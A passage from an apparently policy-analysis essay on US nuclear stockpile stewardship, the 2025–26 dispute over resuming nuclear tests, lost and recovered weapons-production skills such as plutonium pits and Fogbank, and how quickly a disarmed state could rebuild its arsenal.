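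They also doubt that the programme's main product, confidence in the warheads' reliability, is worth much. A typical technical standard is 90 percent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 percent of the specified figure. But deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, and they find it inconceivable that a hostile state would gamble on thousands of American warheads failing.

Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They write that the nuclear parts of American weapons have always performed at the specified yield, which is hard to reconcile with the two disappointing warheads in the 1987 report. They also quote George Miller, by then a former director of Livermore, who said in 2022 that tests were "frequently not even the most important part" of certification. In 1987 Miller and his co-authors had called testing the most important step. He stressed expert judgement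 both times, but a senator could easily have drawn opposite conclusions about a test ban from the two statements. These problems don't undermine the argument about deterrence, because an adversary would take little comfort from a warhead that fell somewhat short of its specified yield.

Rivals' reactions are harder to establish. In 1994 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the American government, warned that other nations might see stewardship as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons." Russia, China, Britain and France now have similar programmes. In 2014 France opened a laser comparable to Livermore's, and satellite images show China building one at Mianyang, the home of its design laboratory. The Chinese experimental bay is about 50 percent larger than the American one.

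These programmes fit the idea that stewardship spreads by imitation, but states that had stopped testing would need some such programme whatever the Americans did. China needs one more than the United States does, because it has data from only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand American ones. It could also use its laser for fusion energy research. Prager and Córdova Carrizales also cite India, whose ambassador refused in 1996 to accept limits while other countries would not commit to eliminating their weapons. The complaint they quote was about those countries' arsenals and would have applied with or without American stewardship.

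The two critics also worry about new nuclear states. Robert Goldston and Alexander Glaser of Princeton warned in 2011 that success at the National Ignition Facility could greatly increase fusion research worldwide, and with it the risk of proliferation. The safeguards effectively require a laboratory to publish so that it can attract good scientists, and other countries may therefore learn from its work.

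Prager and Córdova Carrizales compare three policies. They argue that the present one, stewardship without tests, contributes to an arms race. Tests with little or no stewardship would probably be worse, since other countries would have a strong reason to test too. They prefer having neither, and would keep a smaller programme for safety and security, accepting slightly less assurance of reliability. They don't discuss a fourth policy, stewardship with tests, although the Trump administration has considered it.

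They concede that many people in the weapons complex would oppose their preferred policy. This may understate the difficulty, because the 1995 bargain was made largely to win those people over, and under Clinton's last safeguard a loss of confidence in one important warhead could justify leaving the treaty. Any plan to shrink the laboratories would first have to change who decides whether the weapons are good enough, or the standard for deciding.

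### Maintenance and new design

A rival would worry less if it could see that a laboratory was only maintaining old weapons. The Department of Energy's budget request describes one set of subcritical testing equipment that is used to assess the stockpile, design nuclear explosive packages and certify weapons, which suggests that an inspector watching an experiment would struggle to tell its purpose. The department's Assessment Science programme likewise supports both the yearly check on existing warheads and the certification of future ones.

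Other governments know that the United States is developing new warheads mainly because American officials announce it. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production. The agency is running seven warhead modernisation programmes. The B61-13, a new variant of an old bomb, entered production in May 2025, almost a year early. NNSA expects to produce the W87-1, for land-based missiles, from the early 2030s and the W93 from the mid-2030s. Funding for the W93 would rise from $807 million to $1.1 billion in 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026).

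In 2025 NNSA set up a team that is meant to work faster and aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver something usable two years after that. NNSA is also studying better ways to destroy hard and deeply buried targets. These would include the kind of tunnels where Drell and Jeanloz thought a disarmed state could protect its ability to rebuild. A proposed cut in funding for the clean-up of former weapons sites would help pay for the expansion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*.

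Stewardship's 1994 strategy document stated that "No new weapons are being designed," but it also called for scientific breakthroughs that could support new designs if the country ever needed them. A rival that suspected in the 1990s that the laboratories would eventually return to designing weapons would have been right. Prager and Córdova Carrizales date the change of emphasis to 2018, when competition between the nuclear powers was growing. This suggests that worsening relations created the demand for new weapons, and that keeping the laboratories allowed the country to meet that demand much faster.

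It is still unclear how good the preserved skills are. The W93 is years from production, and there will be no explosive test to check whether designers who have never seen one can do what their teachers did. The critics fear that a sufficiently novel design would create pressure to resume testing, and if it did, a laboratory that survived because of the test ban could eventually help end the ban.

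Less information is available about China. Its government has not announced the Mianyang laser, so foreign analysts have to judge the laser's purpose from the size of a building. A rival can learn far more from published American budgets than from any view of the equipment, provided it believes the budgets.

### The argument over testing since October 2025

At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) tried to make sense of the order, which was addressed to a department that doesn't test warheads. Some people expected nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle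 the matter.

President Putin responded within a week by telling his ministries to draw up proposals on preparing for possible Russian tests. Russia had already withdrawn its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 to match the American position.

The officials responsible for American warheads had not been asking for explosive tests. Williams told senators at his April 2025 confirmation hearing that he would not recommend them, though he added that the decision was above his "pay grade" (Arms Control Association, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). In January 2026 he said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on the question (Salem 2026, *NNSA's Williams*). The head of Strategic Command also saw no need for tests (Air Force Times, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*).

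The administration bases its case on allegations that Russia secretly carried out a test with a nuclear yield in 2019 and that China did so in 2020. Both governments deny it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration was still working out how to implement Trump's order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions.

In May 2026 Wright said there was no need for explosive testing, but Salem (2026), in *Wright*, reported that Wright and Williams both acknowledged the president could still choose it. Wright said a president might have "other reasons". The bargain of the 1990s did not cover such reasons. It was based on the assumption that a president would resume testing because a warhead had become doubtful, and the directors were given the job of saying whether one had. A president who wants to match a rival or send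 a signal can test however confident the directors are. Titus (2026), who represents a Nevada district near the site of more than 900 past tests, proposed a firmer barrier in *Statement of the Honorable Dina Titus*, a law against explosive testing.

The laboratories' knowledge of explosions also helps them detect other countries' nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to study how to detect a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground chamber muffles the shock. NNSA (2026) described China's alleged test of June 2020 as one of this type. Clinton had conceded in 1995 that American monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests, and he made research to improve it one of his safeguards. "It takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities," Williams said of the experiment. Ford makes a similar argument for keeping weapons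 experts after disarmament. But foreign observers who detect an underground explosion at the American test site must decide whether to believe the official account of it.

A few days later, news outlets reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. China had raised the idea, and the two sides had talked about American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). American officials were also willing to discuss test sites, but China still refused talks that might limit its arsenal, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026). Visits to test sites might build more confidence than visits to laboratories, since fresh tunnels are easier to recognise than the purpose of a computer model. A host may also show visitors very little,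 as when Chinese visitors to Los Alamos in 1979 heard about solar energy, by Hecker's account.

### How far the case applies at zero

The American experience makes it more plausible that a government could keep a design laboratory open for decades after ending some of its most important work. The Livermore scientists feared that expertise would start to fade within a few years, but the laboratories still recruit, run experiments and certify the stockpile. Doing so has required a great deal of money and a purpose that scientists and Congress could accept.

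That purpose depended on the warheads. Surveillance gives the staff warheads to examine each year and faults to explain. If the country had no warheads, the staff might have stored components, or only drawings and old data, and the directors would have to judge whether the country could rebuild a weapon that no longer existed. Thirty years of stewardship is little evidence of whether the staff's skills would survive with only those materials to work on.

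Disarmament would also weaken Prager and Córdova Carrizales's case for a smaller laboratory. They can dismiss small doubts about reliability today because no enemy would bet on thousands of warheads failing. But a state that had just rebuilt its first bomb would have only one, and both it and its rival would care very much whether that bomb worked.

Rivals would probably also grow more suspicious of the laboratories after disarmament. As long as the United States has thousands of warheads, its laboratories add fairly little to what Russia or China already has to fear. Once the warheads were gone, a laboratory could be the most threatening thing a state still had, so even a mild reaction to stewardship today would not show that rivals would tolerate the same laboratories then.

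Negotiators would also have to be careful about copying Clinton's last safeguard. Under the test ban, a loss of confidence in a warhead could have led the United States to leave the treaty and test it underground. A similar clause in a disarmament treaty might let a state withdraw and build a bomb because its scientists had lost confidence in their ability to rearm.

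## How weapons skills were lost and recovered

A disarmed state's scientists could have good reason to lose that confidence. Since the Cold War, the United States has twice found that it could no longer make something its warheads needed, even though it still had laboratories, money and thousands of warheads to study. It recovered the skill both times, but later than officials had planned. The two cases give some idea of how long a hedge lasts when it depends on people's skills.

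### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

Until 1989 the United States made its plutonium pits at Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado. The government then closed the plant because of plutonium contamination, halfway through a run of pits for the W88, a warhead for Trident submarine missiles. Ford explains that officials felt no particular need for more pits at first, because the Cold War was winding down. They changed their minds after testing stopped in 1992. Surveillance of the W88 took pits out of the stockpile, and the laboratories needed to replace them.

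Los Alamos took over pit production. It had the design and the plutonium, and the weapons complex still had some experienced staff. Even so, the laboratory did not deliver its first new pit until 2003, and none passed an NNSA quality review until 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed.

Los Alamos also faced problems beyond lost knowledge. Rocky Flats was built before modern health and environmental rules, so Los Alamos could not copy all of its methods and had to develop some from scratch. It also had less space and expected to make fewer pits, so it chose a different manufacturing process. The new pits behaved slightly differently from the old ones. Even a small difference mattered because the W88 is a demanding design and the laboratory had to show, for the first time, that a new pit was good enough without a nuclear test.

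A government rebuilding weapons in an emergency might waive some safety rules and accept weaker proof that a pit would work, but it would probably have fewer experienced people. "We could do it after ten years," one expert told Ford, "but it was really hard." The expert wondered whether anyone could do it after twenty or fifty years.

Approving one pit is also far short of running a production line. The government now wants 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) that NNSA had no comprehensive schedule or cost estimate for this plan. NNSA promised a first estimate of the full cost by April 2024, but according to GAO, it still had none that met the auditors' standards two years after that date. It also had not produced the master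 schedule for plutonium work that GAO asked for in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

In February 2026 GAO reported that the Savannah River plant would be finished in September 2035 and cost over $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Two causes GAO gave for delays at Los Alamos have little to do with forgetting how to make a pit. One was a decision to concentrate on the first pit for the new W87-1 warhead, and the other was difficulty buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

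Outsiders cannot easily tell how many pits Los Alamos is making. Congress required at least 10 in the 2024 financial year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, but when The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman said the answer was classified. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Wright told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). The goal was 80 a year by 2030, which seems very optimistic because the plant that is supposed to make 50 of those will not be ready until 2035, and Ford thought Los Alamos had little room to expand.

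### Fogbank

Fogbank, a material whose exact nature is secret, is used in the W76, another submarine warhead. In 2000 NNSA began planning to refurbish the W76, which meant making fresh Fogbank for the first time since the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the original makers had kept few records, that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant at Y-12 remained after the production facilities closed in the 1990s.

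NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and drew up a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) didn't follow its plan for making the warhead material Fogbank again. The new plant opened about a year late, after NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years, so it was also out of practice at construction. Work at the pilot plant stopped when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and although it resumed in 2004, the staff did less than planned. NNSA had dropped the substitute material in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could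 make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not prevent a delay, and the first warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant on standby.

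GAO put most of the blame on management, noting that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay in the whole programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning had done at least as much harm as a shortage of trained people. In answers the Center published, NNSA admitted losing many experienced staff but denied losing the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, and said the new material was at least as good as the old.

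That denial is hard to reconcile with Ford's account of the eventual success. When the scientists finally made good Fogbank, they did not at first know what had fixed it. Later research found that the old process had worked partly because of something its operators had introduced unintentionally. Better records might not have saved much time, because the original makers could not have written down what they didn't know. Better management would have left more time to find the fault but would not have prevented it.

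### Skills that live in people

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi had already argued that nuclear weapons depend on knowledge of this kind in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they pass on by working together. If designers stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, a later government's task would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. In that qualified sense, they argued, the world could uninvent nuclear weapons.

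Their evidence starts with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. Its physicists expected that producing the nuclear material would be hard and turning it into a bomb would be easy, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi from the same year. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

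Countries that tried to copy the result also struggled. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted, but its staff needed time to learn to use it.

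The Soviet case is ambiguous because much of those four years went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, as the two authors acknowledge. A disarmed state that had kept its plutonium would not need to make more. All these countries were also building their first bomb, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly a former nuclear power could relearn. The American experience with pits and Fogbank is better evidence, and it broadly supports the argument.

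MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that computer codes had not replaced human judgement. The researchers estimated that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast.

Congress had similar worries and set up a commission under Admiral H. G. Chiles to study the weapons workforce. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) found that over 34 percent of the workforce was older than 50, compared with slightly over 20 percent of scientists and engineers nationally. More than 60 percent of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. New designers needed at least five years of work alongside senior colleagues before becoming fully independent, so the laboratories had to start training replacements before the older designers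 retired.

Much of the damage came from how the complex had shrunk. Managers cut back on hiring and offered older workers incentives to retire early, as an ordinary company might. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions and lost more than 400. Y-12, which later had trouble with Fogbank, hired 60 people for weapons work and lost over 1,200. A successful nuclear test had also been the usual proof that a designer was fully trained, and that proof was no longer available once testing ended.

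GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) gives the closest later figure, with about 37 percent of workers with critical skills at or near retirement age. It isn't quite the same measure, so it doesn't show that the problem had grown worse. GAO judged the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep such workers generally effective, although it found that new staff waited a long time for security clearances. A 2022 review nevertheless called for a plan to revitalise the scientific workforce and its facilities, and GAO has since examined NNSA's response.

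Some of the commission's remedies would be hard to use after disarmament. The commission wanted the president and Congress to keep telling the staff that their mission would remain vital for the long term, and to separate that commitment from anyone's hopes of eliminating nuclear weapons. A government that had just eliminated them could hardly do so. It would have to persuade talented young scientists to spend their careers preparing for something it hoped would never happen. Ford quotes a study of the American complex that said that when such work loses its appeal, "Knowledge walks out the door, and the best leave first."

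The commission also proposed a reserve of former weapons workers, modelled on military reserves, because the Department of Energy had no systematic plan for recalling people with rare skills. Several sites called on retired staff, but the commission found no plans for recalling people who had moved to other work, even at the same site. A disarmed state could run such a reserve cheaply, but rivals might well see it as a mobilisation plan. In some abolition studies, inspectors would monitor former weapons workers instead.

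### A first bomb and a modern warhead

Livermore's "Nth Country Experiment" in the 1960s seems to contradict all this. It tested whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory chose three young physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about the subject, and let them use only unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether such people "could produce a credible weapon design", which the three physicists did.

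Whether three beginners or a large laboratory is the better guide depends on what a state wants to build. The beginners only had to produce a design on paper, without obtaining plutonium, running a factory or solving the engineering problems that had occupied thousands of people at wartime Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a government willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

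A modern American warhead has to meet a much higher standard. It must fit on a missile and survive the flight, and the laboratories must be able to certify that it will work. Ford points out that the bombs of the 1940s were large, inefficient and unsuited to today's delivery systems. He also warns that inexperienced staff would struggle to rebuild the present designs.

Recovery time also depends on urgency. The Soviet Union copied an entire bomb in four years, while the United States needed eighteen to replace a closed plant and get one part of one warhead approved. Stalin's scientists were working as fast as they could to make any bomb that would explode. The Americans already had thousands of warheads and wanted a part that would perform almost exactly like the one it replaced. The American delays are therefore a poor guide to how long a frightened government would take to make its first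 weapon, though they may be a better guide to how long it would take to rebuild a modern arsenal.

A state considering a hedge should therefore estimate separately how long it would take to build a first usable weapon and a dependable modern force. If the state still has nuclear material, the time to a first weapon probably grows slowly as skills fade, because the basic physics is easy to recover. The time to a modern force could grow from years to decades within a generation. Ford suggests that a state might plan for both, building a few easy weapons first and adding more demanding designs later.

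This weakens the case for a laboratory in the early stage of rearmament, which Schelling thought was the most dangerous. He feared that the first few weapons would decide a race to rearm, and a state needs a mature laboratory least for those weapons. Experienced designers would still save time and make the government more confident that its first bomb would work. But a laboratory that had badly declined might still alarm rivals even when it was of little use to its owner.

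Such a decline can be hard to notice. NNSA knew for seven years that Fogbank might cause trouble, but didn't learn that its new process was failing until it tried to produce the material in earnest. A disarmed state that wanted to know its real lead time would have to make parts occasionally, which would require working plants. Simpler designs would reduce the risk. When Sandia took over production of a warhead component from a larger plant in Florida in the 1990s, it worked on a design that was easier to produce, and it was making the component by 1999.

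### When one side forgets faster

Some supporters of abolition welcome the loss of skill. According to Ford, they favor letting states keep a capacity to rearm because it would reassure governments at first and then quietly decay. The nuclear powers might eventually find that they had disarmed more thoroughly than they meant to. Ford calls this hope "stealth disarmament".

Ford objects that states would lose weapons skills at different rates. A dictatorship might order its weapons scientists to stay in their jobs, while a market economy would have to compete for them. A country with simple designs would need less skill to rebuild its weapons than one with complicated designs. One side could then gain a temporary nuclear monopoly because the other had lost a skill without knowing it.

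The example of Arden and Borland, the two invented rivals, shows how serious such a loss could be. Suppose both have lead times of 20 weeks and take 6 weeks to respond to cheating, so that a cheater's monopoly lasts 6 weeks. If Borland has lost a process, as the United States did with Fogbank, and needs an extra 52 weeks to recover it, its lead time rises to 72 weeks. If Arden then cheats, its monopoly lasts 58 weeks (6 plus 72, minus 20), as long as the one it gained in the original example by destroying Borland's laboratory and plant.

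The effect on deterrence depends on who knows about the loss. If neither government does, Arden still expects Borland to rearm in 20 weeks and has as much reason as before not to cheat. Deterrence weakens if Arden finds out, perhaps through spies. If Borland finds out first, it has strong reason to hide the problem and start practising again, and Arden may mistake the practice for a breakout. Ford thinks that fear of such losses might push states to develop simpler warheads before abolition, and perhaps even to test them.

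Abolition does not have to depend on people forgetting how to build the bomb, though. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton (2009) accept that nobody can disinvent it, but reply that this is true of every human creation. Governments have still banned dangerous ones, including the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so a ban can work while the knowledge survives. A nuclear ban would need much stronger enforcement, because a secret producer of nuclear weapons might be able to dictate terms to its neighbours, while a secret producer of banned chemicals gains only some money.

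Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as part of a deliberate policy to maximise irreversibility, or how costly and slow disarmament would be to undo. In his view, this means "unmaking" the whole weapons complex, including its materials, skills and institutions, and setting up new forms of governance. If rivals did this openly and in step, they would have less reason to fear that only one of them was losing its skills. Comparing their progress would still be hard, because inspectors can confirm that a plant has closed much more easily than they can measure what its former staff remember.

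## Relying on the capacity to build instead of stored warheads

Ritchie would have states unmake their weapons complexes, but American policy since 2001 has aimed to make the country's own complex work faster. Officials said the country could store fewer warheads if its laboratories and plants could fix, adapt or produce them within a planned time, which they called a responsive infrastructure. This policy is far from disarmament, because the deployed warheads would remain, but a state with no warheads would depend entirely on the same capacity to build them.

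### How the United States came to store so many warheads

The large American reserve is fairly recent. In *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2008), Robert Gates, then defence secretary, and Samuel Bodman, then energy secretary, explain that the United States kept few spare warheads during the Cold War. The country had a large deployed force, they write, and its plants were always running. It designed warheads to last ten to fifteen years and then replaced them with new types, so the plants could deal quickly with a faulty one. That arrangement ended between 1989 and 1993, as pit production, warhead development and testing stopped in turn.

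The Clinton administration filled the gap with stored warheads. Its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study of nuclear forces and policy, set out a "lead and hedge" policy of leading the way in cuts while keeping the means to reverse them. The administration kept the reserve in case Russia or another power became more threatening, or a whole type of American warhead failed.

President George W. Bush's review, finished in December 2001, proposed relying on production again. The old "triad" had been land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The "New Triad" consisted of strike weapons (nuclear and conventional), defences, and a responsive infrastructure. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Responsive Force* (2002), General John Gordon, then head of the NNSA, told senators that a competitor would have to conclude that it could not build up its forces faster than the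 United States could respond. Until the plants were ready, many of the withdrawn warheads would go into a stored "responsive force".

### "Phantom reductions"

In May 2002 Bush and President Putin signed a treaty limiting each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Civiak (2002), in *More Work for the Weapons Labs, Less Security for the Nation*, called the American cuts "phantom reductions", because the treaty did not oblige either country to destroy a single warhead. Robert Civiak had overseen the weapons programme's budget at the White House until 1999, and he wrote the report for Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based in Livermore. His estimates, in warheads, show where the withdrawn weapons would go:

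| Category | 2002 | Planned for 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads that the treaty counts | 6,200 | 1,700–2,200 |
| Other deployed warheads, including those for submarines under repair | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Responsive force and spares | 700 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Inactive warheads, stored without tritium | 2,700 | 5,700 |
| Total | 10,700 | 10,700 |

Civiak also expected Russia to copy the policy and keep its own withdrawn warheads, in stores that thieves could enter more easily.

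Other critics said the reserve made the cuts meaningless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. The administration replied that it could make deep cuts in deployed forces only because it could reverse them. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld added that the United States could not make new warheads, so it would have to use stored ones if one type failed. His point justifies a reserve, though not necessarily one of several thousand warheads.

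Civiak was right about the treaty but wrong about the stockpile. In 2004 Bush approved a cut of more than 40 percent in the whole stockpile by 2012, and he ordered a further cut in 2007. Outside groups estimated that the 2004 decision alone would leave about 6,000 warheads. These reductions took place although no treaty required them. But dismantling a warhead usually leaves its pit in a vault, so part of the reserve survived as stored pits.

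### The bargain between warheads and plants

Gates and Bodman made further cuts in the reserve conditional on proof that the plants could produce enough components, especially pits. Until then, the United States would keep more stored warheads than it wanted. Gates and Bodman thought the main steps could take about ten years.

President Obama's 2010 review kept the idea but dropped the New Triad. *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2014) quotes its promise that restored facilities would let the country "begin to shift away from retaining large numbers of non-deployed warheads". The review also included plans for a "surge production" capacity in case of a geopolitical surprise. Opponents of warhead cuts also tied them to new plants, as Republicans in Congress obtained a pledge to modernise the complex in return for ratifying New START, the 2010 treaty that limited deployed warheads.

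Dallas Boyd, a policy analyst at the defence contractor Leidos, thought this was a trap. Gates had said in 2008 that there was "absolutely no way" to keep a credible deterrent with fewer warheads unless the country tested or modernised. The government then cut warheads and postponed the new facilities. Taken literally, Gates's statement implied the deterrent was already losing credibility, which no official wanted to admit.

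The 2018 review found that the infrastructure was still far from responsive, and in 2023 a bipartisan commission again called responsive infrastructure a necessary part of the hedge, as Scheber recounts. New START has since ended, and Inkstick's commentary *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues against enlarging the arsenal in its absence. The Trump administration's own strategy review was still to come in August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Scheber wants plants that could expand beyond the planned 80 pits a year, because he thinks a capacity based only on today's stockpile would be too small a hedge. Officials once offered new plants as a way to store fewer warheads, but the country may now end up with both the plants and the stored warheads.

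### The response times officials set

Gordon gave the Senate a set of target times in February 2002. His successor, Linton Brooks, gave another set in March 2004 that shortened the target for a new warhead from about five years to three or four.

| Task | Gordon, 2002 | Brooks, 2004 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a serious fault in the stockpile | 1 year | 1 year | Most cases are secret |
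| Start making new components | About 3 years | No separate goal | The date for 80 pits a year has slipped from 2030 to about 2035 |
| Adapt an existing warhead | No separate goal | 18 months | No general record; the B61-13 bomb entered production almost a year early |
| Develop a new warhead and begin production | About 5 years | 3–4 years | Nobody has done it; NNSA expects the W93 in the mid-2030s |
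| Prepare a nuclear test | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months, with limited instruments |

The complex has clearly missed its goals for testing and has never shown that it can meet its goal for a new warhead. Between 1945 and 1992 the United States introduced a new type every nine months on average, but it had production lines and a test site in constant use. A 2012 National Research Council study concluded that a weapon with new military characteristics would take significantly longer than two or three years. Boyd doubts that the complex could meet even its one-year goal for repairs. Finding a remedy may take less time than applying it, since crews would have to service warheads spread among missile silos, submarines and bomber bases.

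He also thinks the testing goal was pointless. In peacetime the moratorium rules out a test, and a crisis bad enough to end the moratorium would probably move too fast for a test to matter. Scheber instead wants the Nevada site ready within two years. Officials assume that a president would order a test only in a national emergency, and he sees little sense in an emergency measure that takes three years. NNSA has had no money specifically for test readiness since 2010 and says its subcritical experiments keep most of the skills in use. Preparing the site faster might save little time. Civiak pointed out that the laboratories used to need two or three years to design a test and build the device for it.

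Some official definitions were too vague for anyone to tell whether the complex had met them. In 2006 NNSA described responsiveness as "understanding needs and having the capability to meet those needs" with a defined set of capabilities. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos scientist whom Boyd quotes, said experts had not agreed on how many weapons the country should be able to rebuild, or how quickly. A rival would also have trouble interpreting the policy, and if it had believed the announced goals, it would have prepared for a much faster American complex than the one that existed.

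### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Gates and Bodman wanted to replace the old warheads gradually with a Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW). It would do the same military job but tolerate more ageing and less precise manufacture. It would also contain fewer hazardous materials and have better protection against accidents and theft. The laboratory directors believed they could certify it without a nuclear test. Once enough RRWs were in service, the United States could retire many of the warheads it kept in case one type failed. Livermore and Los Alamos produced competing designs in about ten months in 2005 and 2006. Congress later refused to fund the programme, and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009.

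Supporters also wanted the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) because developing it would give staff practice. In *The US nuclear weapons infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime* (2009), John Immele and Richard Wagner argued that a weapons complex that only makes parts from decades-old blueprints loses competence and cannot attract talented people. The RRW had already taken staff through computer design, experiments, new engineering drawings, and discussions with the plants and the armed forces. They thought this work would be worth doing even if the weapon never entered service.

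After the cancellation, the laboratories mostly refurbished old warheads, so the following years are a rough test of that argument. They continued to certify the stockpile and have finished or begun refurbishing almost every type of warhead. If their job is to judge and maintain existing weapons, they seem to have managed without a new design.

The evidence is worse for the laboratories' ability to create a warhead. Scheber says that refurbishment uses only some of the necessary skills at a time, and that nobody has taken a design through the whole process for decades. In 2015 he and John Harvey, a former NNSA official, found that the laboratories relied too heavily on computer simulation. "The codes always lie," one experienced designer had said, and a newcomer who has done few experiments may not know where they are wrong. Another designer wanted about twelve full-scale trials with substitute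 materials, called hydrodynamic tests, each year. The laboratories conducted four in 2013 and seven in 2014, and the main Los Alamos facility conducted four in 2023.

In a law for the 2016 fiscal year, Congress set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to exercise every skill needed to take a nuclear weapon from first concept to deployment, without producing one. Scheber complains that NNSA's yearly stewardship plans report no specific action under the program.

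However, the RRW was a limited test of design skill. Its designs stayed close to ones the country had tested before 1992, and some of its designers had probably taken part in those tests. The quick 2005 competition showed that the laboratories could still design a warhead thirteen years after the last test, with veterans to guide the work. The W93 should show whether people who have only refurbished old weapons can do the same.

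### How long it would take to replace a reserve

Suppose the United States dismantled its reserve and later wanted to rebuild it. The size of the reserve was classified when Immele and Wagner wrote, so this example assumes 2,000 warheads. It also assumes that each warhead needs one new pit, the plants always meet their targets, and other parts never cause delay. The rates are official goals, none of which the complex has reached.

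| Pits a year | Basis | Years to make 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Los Alamos goal, now due in 2028 | 67 |
| 50 | Savannah River goal, due in about 2035 | 40 |
| 80 | Both sites together | 25 |
| 40 | Both sites, with half the pits going to deployed weapons | 50 |

If Los Alamos made 30 pits a year from the start of 2028 and the combined rate reached 80 at the start of 2035, the country would have 210 pits by then. The other 1,790 would take about 22 more years, until 2057. This schedule is optimistic because the new W87-1 and W93 warheads will need pits from the same supply.

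Gates and Bodman published a similar calculation for replacing the whole stockpile. Replacing 3,500 warheads would have taken until 2066 at 80 pits a year, or until 2051 at 125 a year. They used these dates to argue for the possibility of a larger plant, but the dates also show that a plant of the planned size could not quickly replace several thousand stored warheads.

The plants are better suited to a smaller task, such as replacing a single type of warhead. If a type with 300 warheads failed, the two sites could replace them all in just under four years, or Los Alamos alone could do so in ten. Planned production could therefore become a reasonable hedge against one faulty type if the country could wait a few years, but it would be a poor hedge against a rival that suddenly doubled its arsenal.

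The result is very different if the dismantled warheads' pits are still usable. The pace would then depend mainly on how fast workers at the Pantex plant in Texas could assemble warheads. Immele and Wagner placed the plant's potential capacity near the top of a scale that ran to more than 1,000 a year. At 1,000 a year, rebuilding the 2,000 warheads would take two years.

### Boyd's comparison of the two hedges

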